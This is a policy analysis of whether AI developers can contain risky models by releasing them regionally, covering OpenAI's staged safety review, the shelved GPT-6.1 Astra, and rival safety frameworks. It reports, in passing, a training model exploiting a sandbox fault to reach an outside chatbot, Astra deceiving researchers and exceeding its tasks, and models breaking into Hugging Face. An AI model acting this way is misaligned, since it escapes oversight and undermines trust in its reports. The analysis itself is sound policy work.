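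A company that releases a riskier model in one country can't count on keeping it there, especially if it publishes the model's weights. When OpenAI delayed an open model in the summer of 2025, Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

Even a small number of downloads can be enough for a model to spread beyond the first country. If 1,000 people there download it and each has a 1% chance of passing it on, the chance that nobody does is less than one in 20,000. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but someone posted them publicly about a week later.

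Hosted services are easier to control because the developer can check users' locations and close accounts, but people get around regional blocks with virtual private networks, borrowed phone numbers and resold accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but in February 2026 it said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the model, to train their own models on its answers. These companies had far more to gain than an ordinary user, so their case shows that determined users can evade a block, but not how many users do.

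Italy provides some evidence about ordinary users. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks in spring 2023, after the data protection authority objected. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for evading blocks rose significantly. Some programmers may have gone back to working without ChatGPT, but others evidently kept using it.

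A regional release contains some harms better than others. If a chatbot gives bad medical advice, most of the harm stays in the release region, because most people elsewhere will use whatever is easily available. But a regional release is a poor way to contain the risk of a cyberattack or a biological weapon, because one capable user is enough and the victims can be anywhere.

When a regulator refuses to approve an open model that is already published in another country, the refusal protects the public less than it seems to. If the EU refused such a model, law-abiding European companies would avoid it, but criminals would still download it. European security researchers might also hesitate to study it, although they would need to know what attackers could do with it.

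The risk that a model will cause harm outside the region where it was released gives its developer a reason for caution only if the developer thinks the harm could be traced to it. Victims in a strict market could then sue, and regulators there could look harder at the developer's next product. But investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used, particularly if someone has modified a downloaded copy.

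### The developer's own release rules

A company's own safety rules could more directly prevent it from releasing a model first where review is weaker, because they can apply before the model is used anywhere. The rules need to cover use by staff and partners and in pilots, as well as the main launch.

OpenAI's current rules do not depend on the country of release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that a model must pass a safety review before each move, and that the review covers both the model and its safeguards:

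- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust a model's training to prevent harm.
- Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and how easily people can monitor it. Staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.
- Before wider release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

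A pilot in India would count as external deployment under this scheme, so the company could not skip the review by calling it a local test. The scheme also covers harm that happens before any release. On 20 September, a model in training used a fault in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the job. Changing the order in which regions get a model would not have protected anyone from a more dangerous version of that incident.

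When OpenAI stages a release, it mainly does so by type of user. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations in a cybersecurity programme and then to paying customers. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for its hacking ability.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's rules faced a harder test in September 2026. The company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. But in internal tests, it deceived researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

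On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain said the company wanted development to be safe "no matter whether that’s in the company, or when we ship it". The news reports of the decision mention no country where OpenAI released the model anyway.

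OpenAI had a good opportunity to release first where safety review was weaker. Its model was valuable but had known defects, and many countries had no law against releasing it. OpenAI could have tried the model in a small foreign market while it worked on the defects, but it gave up the October launch instead. This decision is better evidence of restraint than a written policy because the company lost something by making it.

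This is still only one decision by one company, and OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after its models broke into Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. A scandal in any country could have reduced what investors would pay. The risk of harm across borders may also have mattered, since a model that exceeds its instructions can cause trouble on computers outside its user's country.

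### How far other companies' rules reach

Other developers have similar policies, but they differ on when a check must happen. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they commonly specify when to test, such as during training or before deployment, but stressed that each company's approach is different.

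Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required a safety review before external launches of models with certain dangerous capabilities, and also before large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company would restrict a model it judged high-risk to a small research team and stop work on one it judged "critical". Anthropic's planned evaluators would have nearly the same access as its own risk staff and could publish their findings, which should make it harder to hide a pilot release abroad.

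Outside safety tests have not always been finished before a company's staff began using a model widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one company said that outsiders had finished only some of their tests by then, and another said that they had finished afterwards.

A company can also weaken a rule by defining "release" narrowly. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported concern among civil society groups that Google DeepMind was breaking its safety commitments through a new way of releasing models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public as an "experimental" model in March 2025 and published the safety report only weeks later. A company that doesn't count experimental models as releases could offer one in a single country before completing its safety review.

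The people who set these rules can also overrule or rewrite them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), an internal safety group recommends what safeguards a model needs, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI began tightening its rules, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it could loosen them in the same way.

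Competitors can also reach different conclusions about the same danger. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August, days after Anthropic insisted that its own safeguards were good enough for it to continue. California law slightly limits developers' freedom to act on their own conclusions by requiring the largest ones to follow the safety plans they publish.

### Reputation and lawsuits

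A developer may also fear that an injury in a small market will drive away customers in a large one. Siegmann and Anderljung expect AI companies to be especially sensitive to accusations of double standards, because journalists watch them closely and their employees sometimes protest. They cite criticism of Nestlé for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries, but they do not show that Nestlé lost sales.

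Uber's self-driving car crash in Tempe is the clearest case of harm in one place damaging an AI developer's plans elsewhere. Uber stopped its road tests everywhere for nine months. It sold the self-driving business in 2020, partly because of the crash and partly because the cars were expensive to develop. Its ordinary taxi service continued throughout.

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost more after an accident in California, where the rules were stricter. In October 2023, one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it said the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the company a year later. Without a regulator demanding the facts, the public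 might have learned only that another driver had hit the pedestrian.

Microsoft's Indian test seems not to have hurt the company, since the complaints attracted little attention until after the American launch. The case shows that a developer can't lose its reputation over faults that nobody in its main markets hears about. But the Indian users suffered little harm, so it doesn't show what would have happened after a death.

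Lawsuits are a weaker deterrent when the victims live abroad. The Nigerian families who sued Pfizer in American courts relied on the Alien Tort Statute, which lets foreigners sue over certain violations of international law. The Supreme Court sharply limited the statute's use for events outside the United States in 2013, two years after the families settled. Victims can still sue at home, but the developer may have no assets there.

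Stronger legal protection in a strict market can give a developer with doubts about its product another reason to try it elsewhere. From 9 December 2026, EU states must apply a new product liability law that lets people injured by defective software claim compensation without proving that the developer was negligent. In the earlier formula for the gain from launching first, this raises the cost of an incident in Europe but not in a country with slow courts and small awards.

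### When these restraints fail

Most of these pressures don't apply to small pilots. The developer has not yet paid for a version that complies with EU law, and it may not regard the pilot as a release. Injuries are also harder to notice. If a chatbot seriously harms one user in 5,000, a pilot with 10,000 people will harm about two, who may never learn of each other. A launch to 50 million people would harm about 10,000, and journalists and lawyers would soon hear of them.

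When a product is tied to one place, its risks stay there. A driverless taxi in Phoenix doesn't endanger people in Paris, and Doctronic's location check keeps its prescription service within Utah. These limits make it easier for a careful regulator to run a small trial, but they also let a careless developer confine the risk to people who have little power to object.

A developer's partners may make their own release decisions. If the New Yorker's sources are right, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without completing the joint safety review it had agreed on with OpenAI. A developer can make its review a condition of the contract and withhold the model until the partner passes. It loses that control once it hands over the weights, and it has no such control over strangers who build products on an open model.

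Some companies also have little to lose in strict markets. A start-up that sells only in Kenya has no European revenue to lose by ignoring European standards, and few people in Europe will have heard of it. It may not have a safety policy. It can also download an open model instead of training one, remove the safeguards and offer the result as a local medical chatbot. If Kenya doesn't review the product, probably nobody will before patients use it.
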